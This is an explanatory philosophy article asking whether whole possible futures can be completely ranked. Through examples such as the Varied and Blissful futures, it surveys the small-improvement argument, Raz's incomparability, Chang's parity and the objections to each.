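# Can whole futures be ranked? Incomparability, parity and the small-improvement argument

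## What it means to rank whole futures

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that asks what is good and how good things compare. Many comparisons are easy, such as when one job is better than another or two seats in the same row of a theatre are equally good. But a student choosing between law and philosophy may know plenty about both and find that neither looks better. It would still be odd to call them exactly equal. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how to explain such cases and what follows for rational choice.

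The same difficulty may arise for the whole future of a civilisation, which includes everyone who will ever live in it, what they do, what they feel and how it ends. Philosophers call a complete way things could go an *outcome*, and a whole future is one. People who plan for the very long run often speak of "the best future". The phrase presupposes a ranking of futures with something at the top, and whether such a ranking exists is an open question.

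### Better, worse, equally good

A single relation, "at least as good as", is enough to build a ranking. A is better than B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. A and B are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. They are *unranked* if neither is at least as good as the other, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. The term does not imply any particular explanation.

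A ranking also has to be *transitive*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Much of the debate depends on one consequence of transitivity. If two things are equally good, any improvement to one of them, however small, makes it better than the other. Suppose A and B are equally good, and A+ is a slightly improved version of A. A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so A+ is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A+, then A would be at least as good as A+, because A is at least as good as B. But A+ is an improvement on A, so this is impossible, and A+ must be better than B.

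A ranking is *complete* if it ranks every pair. Height gives a complete ranking of people, since for any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height. Now suppose a teacher counts one pupil as at least as good as another only if she does at least as well in every subject. This relation is transitive, but it doesn't rank two pupils if one does better in mathematics and the other does better in history. Incomplete rankings are therefore coherent, and the dispute is over whether betterness is complete, like height, or incomplete, like the teacher's rule. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The case for comparability* that it is complete, because on their account every comparative expression in natural language gives a complete ranking.

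"Better" is also short for "better in some respect". The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives the example of sticks, where one cannot simply be greater than another but can be greater in length or in mass. She calls this respect the covering consideration. If it does not apply to the things being compared, no comparison is possible. Tastiness, for example, does not apply to the number four or to a dream. For whole futures, the covering consideration is something like overall goodness. Chang argues that a covering consideration must be a value with some content of its own, whereas James Griffin and several others accept a bare notion such as "value". If she is right, anyone who asks which of two futures is better needs some account of what makes a future go well before the question has an answer.

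### Ranking without measuring

An *ordinal* ranking puts items in order, with ties allowed. A *cardinal* scale also measures the size of the gaps between them. Some cardinal scales, such as Fahrenheit, have an arbitrary zero, so their differences are meaningful but their ratios are not. Boiling water is 180 degrees hotter than melting ice, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Other cardinal scales, such as length, have a real zero, so a two-foot stick is both a foot longer than a one-foot stick and twice as long.

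Things can be comparable even if they have no common unit. Chang points out in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject that one act can be morally better than another without being "better by 2.34 units". Things can also be comparable when the size of the difference between them is only rough. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that two poets can be compared more precisely than a poet and a historian.

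Two things are *incommensurable* if no single cardinal scale measures them both. They are *incomparable* if no positive comparative relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", describes how two things do stand to each other, while "not better than" only excludes a relation. The older term, "incommensurable", goes back to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no ratio of whole numbers gives the diagonal of a square whose sides are 1. Their example doesn't meet the definition above, because the real numbers put both lengths on one scale. Aristotle brought the idea to ethics when he suggested that some values were too different for a unit such as money to measure them all.

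Not everyone keeps to this vocabulary, which can confuse newcomers. Joseph Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. *Incommensurable Values*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), calls things incommensurable when they are merely unranked, and incomparable only when no positive relation holds between them. Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, denies the distinction, holding that values without a common measure cannot be compared. Ordinary lists of priorities seem to count against his view, since people draw them up with no unit in mind.

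Some writers also call two goods "incommensurable" when any amount of one, however small, outranks any amount of the other. Griffin calls this trumping. Someone might think, for instance, that no quantity of chocolate could outweigh the use of a little finger. That person has still ranked the two goods, so trumping gives no reason to doubt that a ranking is complete.

Most people assume that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only basic positive relations, an assumption Chang named the Trichotomy Thesis. If it is true, unranked things are always incomparable, because no positive relation holds between them. If there is a fourth basic relation, two things could be unranked but still comparable.

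### The Varied future and the Blissful future

Two imagined futures illustrate the problem. In the *Varied future*, a civilisation fills the space it can reach with art, friendship, discovery and many ways of life. In the *Blissful future*, the same resources support simple, intense pleasure and very little else. Its inhabitants feel wonderful, but they make nothing, learn nothing and know nobody. Suppose both futures contain the same number of lives, since differences in population size raise separate problems.

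This pair of futures is adapted from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought about how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future. *No Easy Eutopia* contrasts a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth, with one of rich lives full of striving, understanding and social connection. Which is better depends on what wellbeing is. Hedonists think that only the quality of conscious experience matters, so on their view the rich lives waste resources that could have supported more bliss. If knowledge, friendship and beauty make a life better in their own right, as objective-list theorists think, the happiness machines may miss almost everything of value.

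These theories mostly support the same policies today, because money, education and health tend to bring people both pleasure and the goods on an objective list. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to break down in a technologically advanced civilisation that can design new kinds of beings. Trade-offs that are marginal in present lives could then mean giving up one good entirely for another, which is one reason to treat the comparison of whole futures separately.

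The hedonist and the objective-list theorist disagree about which future is better, but each of them ranks the two, so their disagreement does not show that the futures are unranked. That claim must come from someone who takes both kinds of good seriously within a single view. She sees that the pleasure in the Blissful future is far deeper than in any life in the Varied future, but that nobody in the Blissful future has ever had a friend or understood a proof. She cannot honestly say that either future is better.

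She can test whether the two futures are equally good by imagining the Varied future slightly improved, with a better orchestra on one of its planets. If the futures had been equally good before, the orchestra would make the Varied future the better of the two, by the reasoning about A and A+. But hardly anyone who couldn't decide between them before will think the orchestra settles the matter. She concludes that the original futures were not equally good. This is a simple example of the *small-improvement argument*, on which most of the case for unranked things rests.

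A person can care about two kinds of good and still rank every pair of futures. She could hold that friendship and pleasure are distinct goods but that an hour of friendship is worth exactly three hours of a certain pleasure, and with enough such exact rates her ranking would be complete. Someone who cares about only one kind of good may still have unranked pairs. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and Andersson and Hsieh, following Chang, observe that a difference in quality might be enough to make two pleasures incomparable.

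We have some reason to trust judgements about futures less than judgements about careers, because people have watched friends live as lawyers and musicians but nobody has seen a blissful galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves warn that biases are more likely to distort judgements about the value of the future, since experience and theory do little to constrain them. Someone who feels unable to rank the two futures may be failing to imagine them.

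### What an optimizer needs from a ranking

An *optimizer* is any agent, whether a person, an institution or an artificial system, that tries to bring about the best available outcome. A best option is one that is at least as good as every other option available. When the ranking is complete and the list of options is finite, there is always at least one. An optimizer can find it by going through the list in order and keeping the better of each pair, or either one when they tie. Because the ranking is transitive, the last option kept is at least as good as every option discarded.

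The procedure can fail when options are unranked. Suppose the choice is between the Varied future, the Blissful future and a barren future in which nobody lives, and that both inhabited futures are better than the barren one. If the inhabited futures are unranked, neither is at least as good as the other, so none of the three is best.

Optimizers who face risk usually want a number for each future as well as a ranking, so that they can weigh it by its probability. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1. If a guarantee of some future is exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of the best feasible one with extinction otherwise, its value is 0.4. The method requires exactly one such probability for each future, so they assume a complete ranking, an assumption they call "very substantive". If a future can be unranked with a gamble, there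 might instead be a range of probabilities at which neither the guarantee nor the gamble is better.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen observed that people may have to choose before they have finished judging the options. He distinguished optimizing, which requires a best option, from maximizing, which requires only an *undominated* option, meaning one that is not worse than any other available. In the example, the Varied and Blissful futures are both undominated, and the barren one is not. A maximizer can discard nearly every future if unranked pairs are rare, but very few if most good futures are unranked with one another.

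The question is whether whole futures have a complete ranking, or whether pairs like the Varied and Blissful futures are unranked. Most of the evidence comes from much smaller things, such as careers, poets and pleasures, and applying it to a future that contains billions of these requires a further argument. Philosophers also disagree about what the small cases show. Some, including Raz, conclude that the two things are incomparable, meaning that no positive comparative relation holds between them. Chang proposes that they can be *on a par*, comparable by a fourth relation other than betterness, worseness or equality. Others think that the ranking is complete and only seems to have gaps because "better" is vague or because nobody knows which of the three familiar relations holds.

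## The view that some goods are incomparable: de Sousa and Raz

The argument from the better orchestra comes from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Savage and Luce were writing about preferences. Ronald de Sousa, in *The Good and the True* (1974), and Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), then used the idea to argue that some goods cannot be compared. Chang rejects their conclusion but thinks this is the most powerful argument for it.

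### The fairly virtuous wife

De Sousa imagines trying to buy the virtue of a fairly virtuous wife. When he offers $1,000, she prefers neither the money nor her virtue. He expects a higher price to settle the matter, but at $1,500 she is as undecided as before. Everyone prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she is indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue by the same margin.

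In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh quotes the passage, in which de Sousa considers two descriptions of her state of mind. On the first, she is indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, and also between her virtue and $1,500. Since she prefers $1,500 to $1,000, her preferences are not transitive. On the second, her virtue and the money are incomparable, and she was never indifferent between them. De Sousa writes only that he "would prefer to say" the second.

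Many people think nobody should sell such a thing, so the wife may hesitate because she finds the bargain distasteful, not because of any view about how the two goods compare. Raz's best-known example avoids this problem because nobody in it is selling anything.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Raz describes a person who could succeed as a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. Call the legal career A, the musical career B, and the legal career with a slightly higher salary A+. The argument runs as follows.

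1. Neither A nor B is better than the other. This is a judgement about the case, which the person reaches by thinking about what each career offers.
2. A+ is better than A. The two differ only in salary, and more money is an improvement when nothing else changes.
3. A+ is not better than B. This is another judgement about the case. Someone torn between law and music will not usually find that a small rise settles it.
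4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. This follows from transitivity.
5. So A and B are not equally good. If they were, steps 2 and 4 would make A+ better than B, which step 3 denies.
6. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good. This combines steps 1 and 5.
7. So A and B are incomparable. This last step needs the Trichotomy Thesis.

Chang accepts the first six steps and rejects the seventh, because she thinks a fourth relation can hold between the careers. Raz doesn't treat the seventh as a separate step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines two things as incommensurable if it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value", so step 6 is already the conclusion.

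This explains why he treats the failure of a small improvement as the mark of incomparability. A small improvement always breaks a tie, but it can leave incomparable things incomparable. The test therefore distinguishes ties from incomparability, which feel alike to a person who can't choose. Raz allows that some comparisons are unclear only because language is vague, not because the things compared are incomparable.

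Raz thinks that some goods, such as a novel and a war film, are incomparable because they belong to different genres. But a difference in kind isn't enough to make things incomparable. Chang points out that Mozart is plainly more creative than a hopeless painter, although one wrote music and the other painted, and she builds a longer argument against incomparability on cases of this sort. The small-improvement argument does not depend on Raz's explanation, because it needs only one pair of goods for which steps 1 to 3 are true.

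### Choosing without a comparison

Raz thinks that someone choosing between incomparable careers, such as clarinettist and lawyer, can have reasons for each that are enough to justify choosing it. If she becomes a clarinettist, she can explain her choice by talking about music. She doesn't have to show that music is better than law, which would be impossible if the two are incomparable. She has reason to reject careers that would be worse, but she may choose any of the others.

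The choice still matters, because the two careers would give her very different lives. A person may also have no reason to prefer one of two identical tins of soup, but very little depends on which she takes.

Chang disagrees with Raz about justification. She imagines the judge of a piano competition, who must give first prize to Anastice or Beatrice on musical talent alone. The judge might say that Anastice's phrasing was delightful, but Beatrice can reply that her own was more so. Chang concludes that if the two pianists cannot be compared in talent, the judge cannot justify giving the prize to either. She holds that all justified choice depends on comparison, so if incomparability were widespread, practical reason could justify far fewer choices.

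Each view fits its own example. The prize is meant to reward the better pianist, so the judge's reasons must address who was better, whereas a student can choose a career well without choosing the better one. An optimizer is more like the judge than the student because it aims to bring about the best outcome. It can still give good reasons for whichever future it picks, as Raz says, but those reasons will not show that it picked the best one.

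### Refusing to sell a friend

Raz's second argument does not use small improvements. Suppose someone offers a married person a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would refuse and resent the suggestion. Raz thinks such reactions are part of having a marriage or a friendship, and that social conventions determine which reactions count. A person who simply considered the price would have some other kind of relationship.

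Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs the rest of the argument as a process of elimination. Refusing money for a friend expresses a high regard for friendship, so it must rest on some belief about how the two compare. That belief can't be that friendship is worth less, or that the two are equally good, since believing them equal would express just as much regard for money. Raz argues that it can't be that friendship is better either, because anyone who believed that should be glad to pay for a friend, and people are no more willing to buy friends than to sell them. The only belief left is that friendship and money are incomparable.

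"Money" here stands for the ordinary goods it buys, such as cars and holidays. If the money would pay for an operation to save the person's mother, the choice would be between a friendship and a life.

Raz acknowledges that people move away from their friends to take better-paid jobs, and that nobody finds this shocking. He explains that taking money not to see a friend has a symbolic meaning that moving away lacks. Work and friendship are both parts of a life, and people may balance them in their own way, but taking the money shows a lack of loyalty. He adds that a person who thinks money more important than friends is incapable of having friends, but is not mistaken.

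Chang's objections to this are strong. On Raz's account, judging that her friendship is worth more than a dollar disqualifies a person from being a friend, which is hard to believe. Chang also imagines someone who has never considered whether friendship and money are comparable. If a philosopher asked her and she said they were, it would be strange to conclude that none of her friendships had been real.

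Incomparability is also symmetrical, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable does not express a higher regard for either. Chang suspects that the argument is appealing because "incomparable" can also mean "far better than the rest", as when a critic calls a performance incomparable.

A ranking can also explain why people will neither buy nor sell their friends. Suppose a person's first preference is to avoid any direct exchange, her second is to have the friend, and her third is to have the money. She will refuse both to buy a friend and to sell one. Raz grants that this ranking fits what people do, but denies that it captures how they value the goods. He thinks that if friendship were better than money, people who chose money would be acting against reason, and that most of us do not think they are.

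Chang replies that friendship and luxuries are sometimes comparable. Someone who has the necessities of life but neither friends nor luxuries, and who has an equal chance of getting either, would be making a mistake if she pursued the luxuries. Chang also doubts that people would refuse to buy friendship if they could. Years of shared history can't be bought, but she thinks a lonely person might reasonably offer God a yacht in exchange for them.

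Even if Raz is right, the incomparability he describes is relative to the people involved. Friendship and money would be incomparable for people who have friends, but might be comparable for people who don't. His conclusion is therefore hard to apply to whole futures, because a future may contain both sorts of people, and when we ask which future is better overall, we don't ask from the standpoint of either.

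Elizabeth Anderson defends a related view, that a comparison with no practical point is neither true nor false. She thinks ranking all the world's artworks would be pointless in this way. Chang answers that nearly any comparison can come to have a point, as when a committee can fund either a Bach concerto or a Picasso exhibition but not both. Anyone who has to choose between two futures has a practical reason to compare them, so Anderson's argument gives little reason to think futures incomparable. The case for that has to rest mainly on the small-improvement argument.

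### Transitivity or completeness

Raleigh objects that the premises of that argument lead just as easily to a different conclusion. Suppose we keep steps 1 to 3 but assume that the ranking of careers is complete, so that any career is better than, worse than or equally as good as any other. Since neither A nor B is better, they are equally good. But A+ is better than A and not better than B, so betterness is not transitive.

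Both arguments start from the same three judgements. These are inconsistent with transitivity and completeness taken together, but they do not show which of the two to give up. Donald Regan instead rejects the judgements themselves. He thinks a rational person in such a case should conclude only that she is uncertain how the careers compare. Raleigh concludes that the small-improvement argument can persuade only those who already trust transitivity more than completeness. De Sousa's two descriptions of the wife present the same choice, and he only expressed a preference for one description.

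Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter offer a version of the argument that they say does not rely on transitivity. They suppose that A and B are equally good, write this as "A = B", and substitute A for B in the statement that A+ is not better than B. This gives the false result that A+ is not better than A, so they conclude that A and B cannot be equally good. Raleigh replies that logic allows this substitution only when "=" means that A and B are the same thing, and two equally good careers are still different careers. To swap one for the other in a comparison with A+, we must assume that equally good things compare alike with everything else, and that assumption already contains the part of transitivity that the argument needs.

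The best-known independent reason to trust transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she starts with C, she will pay a penny to exchange it for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. She then has C again and is three pennies poorer. Robert Nozick, Arif Ahmed and others reply that a person who sees this coming can refuse to trade. Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz (2020) have since designed a pump that they think works even on someone with foresight.

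Raleigh points out that money pumps for transitivity assume completeness, which makes them an awkward basis for preferring transitivity to completeness. Philosophers have also used money pumps against incomplete preferences, but the result is weaker. Gustafsson argues that a person with incomplete preferences is at most permitted to make the losing trades, whereas the pump for transitivity is meant to show that a person with intransitive preferences must make them.

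Some philosophers reject transitivity outright. Several describe a long series of options in which each seems better than the one before, but the final one seems much worse than the first. Larry Temkin suggests that how good an option is may depend on what we compare it with. If so, the factors that make A+ better than A need not be the ones that matter when we compare A+ with B.

Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central than completeness, and there is good support for this. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, because it is hard to accept even as an ideal. The dispute about language also supports Raleigh's intuition. John Broome thinks that the linguistic evidence supports transitivity but not completeness, while Dorr and colleagues think that it supports both.

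The reverse argument is also of little use for ranking futures. It would let us call the Varied and Blissful futures equally good only if we gave up transitivity, which a ranking requires. We could then no longer substitute one "equally good" future for the other in further comparisons. Raleigh is right that small improvements alone do not refute completeness, but his alternative does not restore the complete ranking that an optimizer wants.

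### How other people judge hard cases

Most of the evidence for steps 1 and 3 is philosophers' reactions to examples that philosophers have invented. Messerli and Reuter tested other people's responses to such examples in *Hard Cases of Comparison* (2016). According to Raleigh, the result suggests that a significant majority of people would violate transitivity. In a hard case, the natural way to do this is to call the two original options equally good but deny that an improved version of one is better than the other.

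The finding is awkward for defenders of the argument, who rely on ordinary judgement for steps 1 and 3 but now have to overrule it at step 4. They might reply that people often make mistakes when they have to keep several comparisons consistent, or that people may use "equally good" to mean only "I can't choose between them". Both replies are plausible, and the second would bring the participants close to Raz's view. But the result counts against the suggestion that the small-improvement argument merely states what most people already think.

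What people say about their preferences may also be a poor guide to what is good. De Sousa's argument is about what the wife prefers, and Raz's is about which career is better. Whether an argument like de Sousa's works depends on what a preference is. Economists often identify a person's preferences with her choices. On that view, a student who enrols in law school has shown that she prefers law, so the argument can't assume that she has no preference. If a preference is a state of mind, she can enrol without preferring law.

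Drawing conclusions about value from preferences requires a further assumption. On a popular view, one thing is better than another exactly when people ought to prefer it. Suppose a student who knows everything relevant about both careers may reasonably prefer neither. If one career were better, she ought to prefer it, so neither is better. Her knowledge matters because if she hesitated out of ignorance, one career could still be better.

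Even a fully informed person might hesitate because "better" is vague. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument can't distinguish this kind of hesitation from incomparability. Raz's definition requires that "A+ is better than B" be false, but a student who won't say that A+ is better may have shown only that the claim is not clearly true.

Espinoza and Gustafsson later raised a different objection: the argument's two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. In reply, Carlson showed in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that changing one of the premises removes the conflict, but the worry about vagueness remains.

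### Larger improvements

A few extra dollars might fail to settle the choice between a legal and a musical career because they are too small to matter in so rough a comparison. That explanation would be much less convincing if the legal career improved enormously and was still not better than the musical one. De Sousa's example already uses a fairly large improvement, a 50 percent increase from $1,000 to $1,500.

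Grant (2014) defends a claim of this kind about legal decisions. He argues that when a judge faces incommensurable options, even a large improvement to one may not make it the uniquely correct choice. Either decision would then be reasonable, though also in a sense arbitrary, in a wider range of cases than if the options were only roughly equal.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has examined whether huge improvements give a better argument for incomparability than small ones. She finds the idea more promising at first, but concludes that there seems to be a way around this argument too. To explain why the cases are puzzling, she suggests that if any options are incomparable, the trouble lies within at least one of them, which resists classification as good, bad or fairly neutral overall.

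An offer of ten million dollars to end a friendship might be an example. Accepting would bring a great gain and a serious loss, and a person may be unable to say whether it would be good for her overall, bad for her or neither. Doubling the money may not settle the question, because she would still lose the friendship.

If Andreou is right, Raz's careers are not incomparable, since both are clearly good. The same goes for the Varied and Blissful futures if each is clearly better than a barren one. A future with both immense happiness and immense suffering would be a more likely candidate for incomparability, since someone might be unable to say even whether it was better than nothing.

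## The view that some goods are on a par: Chang

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that some unranked things are comparable because they are on a par. She takes parity to be as basic a relation as "better", "worse" and "equally good".

Calling two things comparable when neither is better and they are not equally good may sound like a contradiction. It would be one if "incomparable" just meant that none of these three relations holds. Chang answers by imagining someone who calls two things comparable only when one is better than the other. She would have to call two equally good things incomparable, and she seems to have missed a relation rather than just used a word unusually. If people can miss equality, they might also miss something else. So we can sensibly ask whether some positive relation holds between two things when none of the three does, without deciding in advance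 how many positive relations there are.

### The chaining argument

Chang compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity and supposes that they are unranked. She then invents Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor who is plainly less creative than Mozart, and imagines a long series of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Each sculptor differs from the next only slightly and in only one respect, such as originality.

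The argument relies on the principle that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, so he is also comparable with the next sculptor in the series, who is slightly more original, and with each one after that up to Michelangelo. But neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. Some other positive relation must therefore hold between them, which Chang calls being on a par.

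The chain relies only on the principle that a small change cannot make two comparable things incomparable, which Chang finds very hard to deny. It would be strange if a career in hang gliding were comparable with one in corporate law until somebody made a tiny change to one of them. The chain does not assume that two things comparable with a third must be comparable with each other. Anyone who thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable would reject that assumption, because a terrible sculptor like Talentlessi is worse than both of them whatever the relation between them.

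Chang accepts that the principle has exceptions. Suppose that one person's welfare cannot be weighed against another's, and that one state of affairs is better than another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. The states (10, 9) and (9, 10), where the first number is your welfare and the second is mine, are then incomparable, because you do better in one and I do better in the other. Raising your welfare in the second state from 9 to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). So a small change in one respect has made incomparable states comparable. Chang concludes that the principle applies only where we compare things by balancing their good and bad points against each other, and that there may be real incomparability elsewhere.

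The series may also fail if a large enough change brings in a new kind of value. Chang imagines raising a lawyer's salary in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600. Somewhere along the way the lawyer joins the upper class, which may matter in its own right. Chang suggests giving the earlier careers in the series a little of the new value, so that it never appears suddenly. Another solution is to make one career better and the other worse until the two are clearly comparable, then undo the changes one step at a time.

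### Objections to the chain

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objects that changing an option in one respect can create a conflict between two. He gives careers points for salary and working environment. Career A has 10 for salary and 5 for environment, career B has 5 and 10, and career C has 1 and 5. C is worse than B in both respects, so we can rank them without weighing salary against environment. If we raise C's salary score one point at a time, C eventually matches A. But once the score passes 5, C is better than B in salary and still worse in environment, so we can compare them only by weighing one good against the other. Raz and Chang disagree about whether anyone can do this.

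The restriction to goods that we can balance is meant to deal with this, and Chang added it after a referee raised a similar point. The series can then start with a career that already requires weighing, such as one with 6 for salary and 5 for environment. Most people would say that this career is worse than B, because its environment is much worse and its salary only slightly better. Boot replies that anyone who says this is already assuming that five points of environment outweigh one point of salary.

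The reply works against someone who thinks that salary and environment can never be weighed. Raz does not go that far. Boot cites his view that a large amount of one good may be better than a certain amount of another, even if a smaller amount of the first is incomparable with it. On this view, people can weigh the two goods when the difference is lopsided but not when it is close. That position is consistent, but it implies that people can no longer weigh the goods at some point in the series, and Raz has to explain where.

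Boot also points out that at the bottom of the series it would be irrational to choose C over B, whereas at the top a person may reasonably choose either A or B. Several philosophers treat this freedom as a sign of incomparability, so Boot thinks the small-improvement argument supports Raz after all. But Chang can treat the same freedom as a sign of parity. Boot acknowledges that his aim is to undermine her argument, and that he has not proved that the careers are incomparable.

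Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2016) argues that the principle about small differences begs the question and leaves very little room for incomparability. Almost anything has a very bad counterpart that is plainly worse than whatever we compare it with, so wherever the principle holds, a series of small steps will show that the original things are comparable too. Chang's exception for goods that we cannot balance leaves some room. But a defender of incomparability will say that the hard cases are the ones in which balancing fails, and the series of steps gives her no reason to change her mind.

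Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, suspects that the chain is a *sorites*, an argument that depends on a vague word. An example is the argument that someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. Each step seems right because "rich" has no sharp boundary. Elson thinks the principle about small differences may seem true for the same reason. Michelangelo could be clearly incomparable with Mozart, and Talentlessi clearly comparable with him, without an exact point in the series where the change happens.

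Chang foresaw a problem of this kind, and she spends most of her defence arguing that hard cases are not borderline cases of a vague word. She imagines Jack, who must sort people into "bald" and "not bald" and comes to Herbert, a borderline case. Jack may decide by tossing a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other group, they have nothing to argue about. But Jack can't toss a coin to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, and if Jill gives the opposite answer, they really disagree. In *Vague Disagreements*, Magnell (2024) replies that people who explain hard cases by vagueness need not accept that a coin can settle every borderline case.

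Elson's objection does not depend on who is right about the coin. The argument about Jack and Jill is meant to show that Michelangelo is not a borderline case, which Elson can accept. On his alternative, the borderline cases are mediocre sculptors further down the series, who are neither clearly worse than Mozart nor clearly incomparable with him. Chang also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, because things are never more or less comparable, though she doubts that this is decisive. It doesn't seem to be, because if "worse than Mozart" has a vague boundary, and the sculptors beyond it are incomparable with Mozart, then "comparable with Mozart" has a vague boundary too.

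If the boundary is instead sharp, it conflicts with the principle about small differences. Chang would then have to refute the opposing view before using the principle, and the chain would add nothing. Elson concludes that no argument of this form can establish parity. He doesn't claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the chain is definitely a sorites. His conclusion seems right. The chain makes incomparability less comfortable by raising the question of where it begins, but one can reasonably answer that there is no particular point.

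### A difference that favours neither side

The case for parity also depends on whether anyone can explain what parity is. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) starts from differences in value. A difference may favour one side or neither, and its size may be zero or greater than zero. Each of the four relations corresponds to one kind of difference.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one side? | Is its size greater than zero? |
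|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Yes, A | Yes |
| A is worse than B | Yes, B | Yes |
| A and B are equally good | No | No |
| A and B are on a par | No | Yes |

Incomparable things have no difference in value at all, not even a difference of zero.

Chang explains how a difference can have a size but no direction by pointing out that values have qualities as well as quantities. Lemon sorbet is tart and refreshing, while apple pie is sweet and comforting. A thimbleful of sorbet gives less pleasure overall than a generous slice of pie, so one dessert can be better than another despite a difference in quality. But a good bowl of sorbet and an ordinary slice of pie are "in the same neighbourhood", because the difference between them favours neither. The difference is not zero either, because the two pleasures are so unlike. Chang thinks that any two things in the same neighbourhood overall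 but very different in quality are on a par. A teacher may give two essays a B, one for an original idea that the student developed badly and the other for a careful summary of the lectures, and neither need be better.

If one thing is on a par with another, the second is also on a par with the first. Nothing is on a par with itself, and parity is not transitive. For example, pie with whipped cream may be on a par with sorbet, and sorbet with plain pie, even though pie with cream is better than plain pie. Cases of small improvement show this pattern. Chang also concludes that if two careers are on a par in every respect except salary, the better-paid one might still not be better overall.

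Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds the idea of a difference without a direction obscure. Chang had compared it in 1997 to the 345 air miles between London and Glasgow, a distance that does not point north or south. Carlson objects that goodness belongs to each thing separately, as length does, whereas distance belongs only to pairs, so no city is "distancier" than another in the way that one novel can be longer than another. We could instead compare a property that each city has on its own, such as how far north it is, but Glasgow has more of that property, so the difference would have a direction.

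Carlson also considers the suggestion that parity is a difference in the quality of value, not its quantity. He supposes this would mean that things of different quality are never better or worse than each other, or equally good, and replies that they would then look incomparable. The example of the thimbleful of sorbet helps Chang here, because on her later account quality and quantity together determine the overall difference, and things of different quality often are better or worse than each other. Carlson's first complaint is harder to answer. Chang gives convincing examples of things that are close in value and different in kind, but a follower of Raz can accept them and still ask why there must be a difference of some size between the things compared.

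Carlson offers a clearer definition, which uses only the familiar relation "better than". Suppose a legal career and a musical career are unranked. We improve the legal career step by step until anything better than it would also be better than the musical career. Carlson calls this improved legal career "almost better" than the musical career. On his definition, two things are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third thing is either better than one and almost better than the other, or worse than one and almost worse than the other.

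This definition has the logical properties that Chang wants, and it doesn't require differences that lack a direction. But it does not show that the two careers are comparable. Carlson uses the chaining argument to support that claim, and he expects anyone committed to the three familiar relations being the only ones to reject its first step. He argues only that parity would fit his definition if it existed, not that any two things are on a par. Someone who shares Raz's view could accept the whole pattern and call it incomparability.

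Parity also differs from Parfit's idea that some comparisons are imprecise. Chang explains in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that Parfit rejects only the assumption that we can always measure a difference in value in units. He still assumes that the three familiar relations are the only ones, while she rejects that assumption too.

### When either preference is permissible

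Joshua Gert proposed explaining parity in terms of which preferences are rational. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2008) developed this proposal into a general account. He takes a preference to be a disposition to choose one thing over another for reasons, and he assumes the person is familiar with both. On this account, the relations are as follows.

- A is better than B if everyone is rationally required to prefer A.
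- A and B are equally good if everyone is required to be indifferent between them.
- A and B are on a par if it is permissible to prefer A and also permissible to prefer B.
- A and B are incomparable if it is impermissible to prefer either and impermissible to be indifferent.

On Chang's account, two people who know the work of Mozart and Michelangelo equally well may prefer different artists without either being mistaken.

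Gert gave each item a range of permissible strengths of preference. One item was better than another if its whole range lay above the other's. Rabinowicz shows that this model fails for a simple case. Suppose a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa are unranked, and adding $100 to either improves it without making it better than the other. The range for Australia with $100 must then lie entirely above the range for Australia. If Australia's range reaches at least as high as South Africa's, the range for Australia with $100 also lies entirely above South Africa's, making Australia with $100 better than South Africa. If South Africa's range reaches higher, then South Africa with $100 is better than Australia. Either way, one of the improved trips is better than the other destination, which contradicts the case as described.

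Rabinowicz therefore asks which orderings of all the options are permissible. One traveller might put both Australian trips above both South African ones, and another might do the reverse, while each prefers any trip with $100 to the same trip without it. If both orderings are permissible, Australia with $100 is better than Australia, because every permissible ordering puts it higher. But Australia with $100 is still on a par with South Africa, because the two orderings disagree about which is better. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005) also argues that a model based on ranges of value cannot represent parity.

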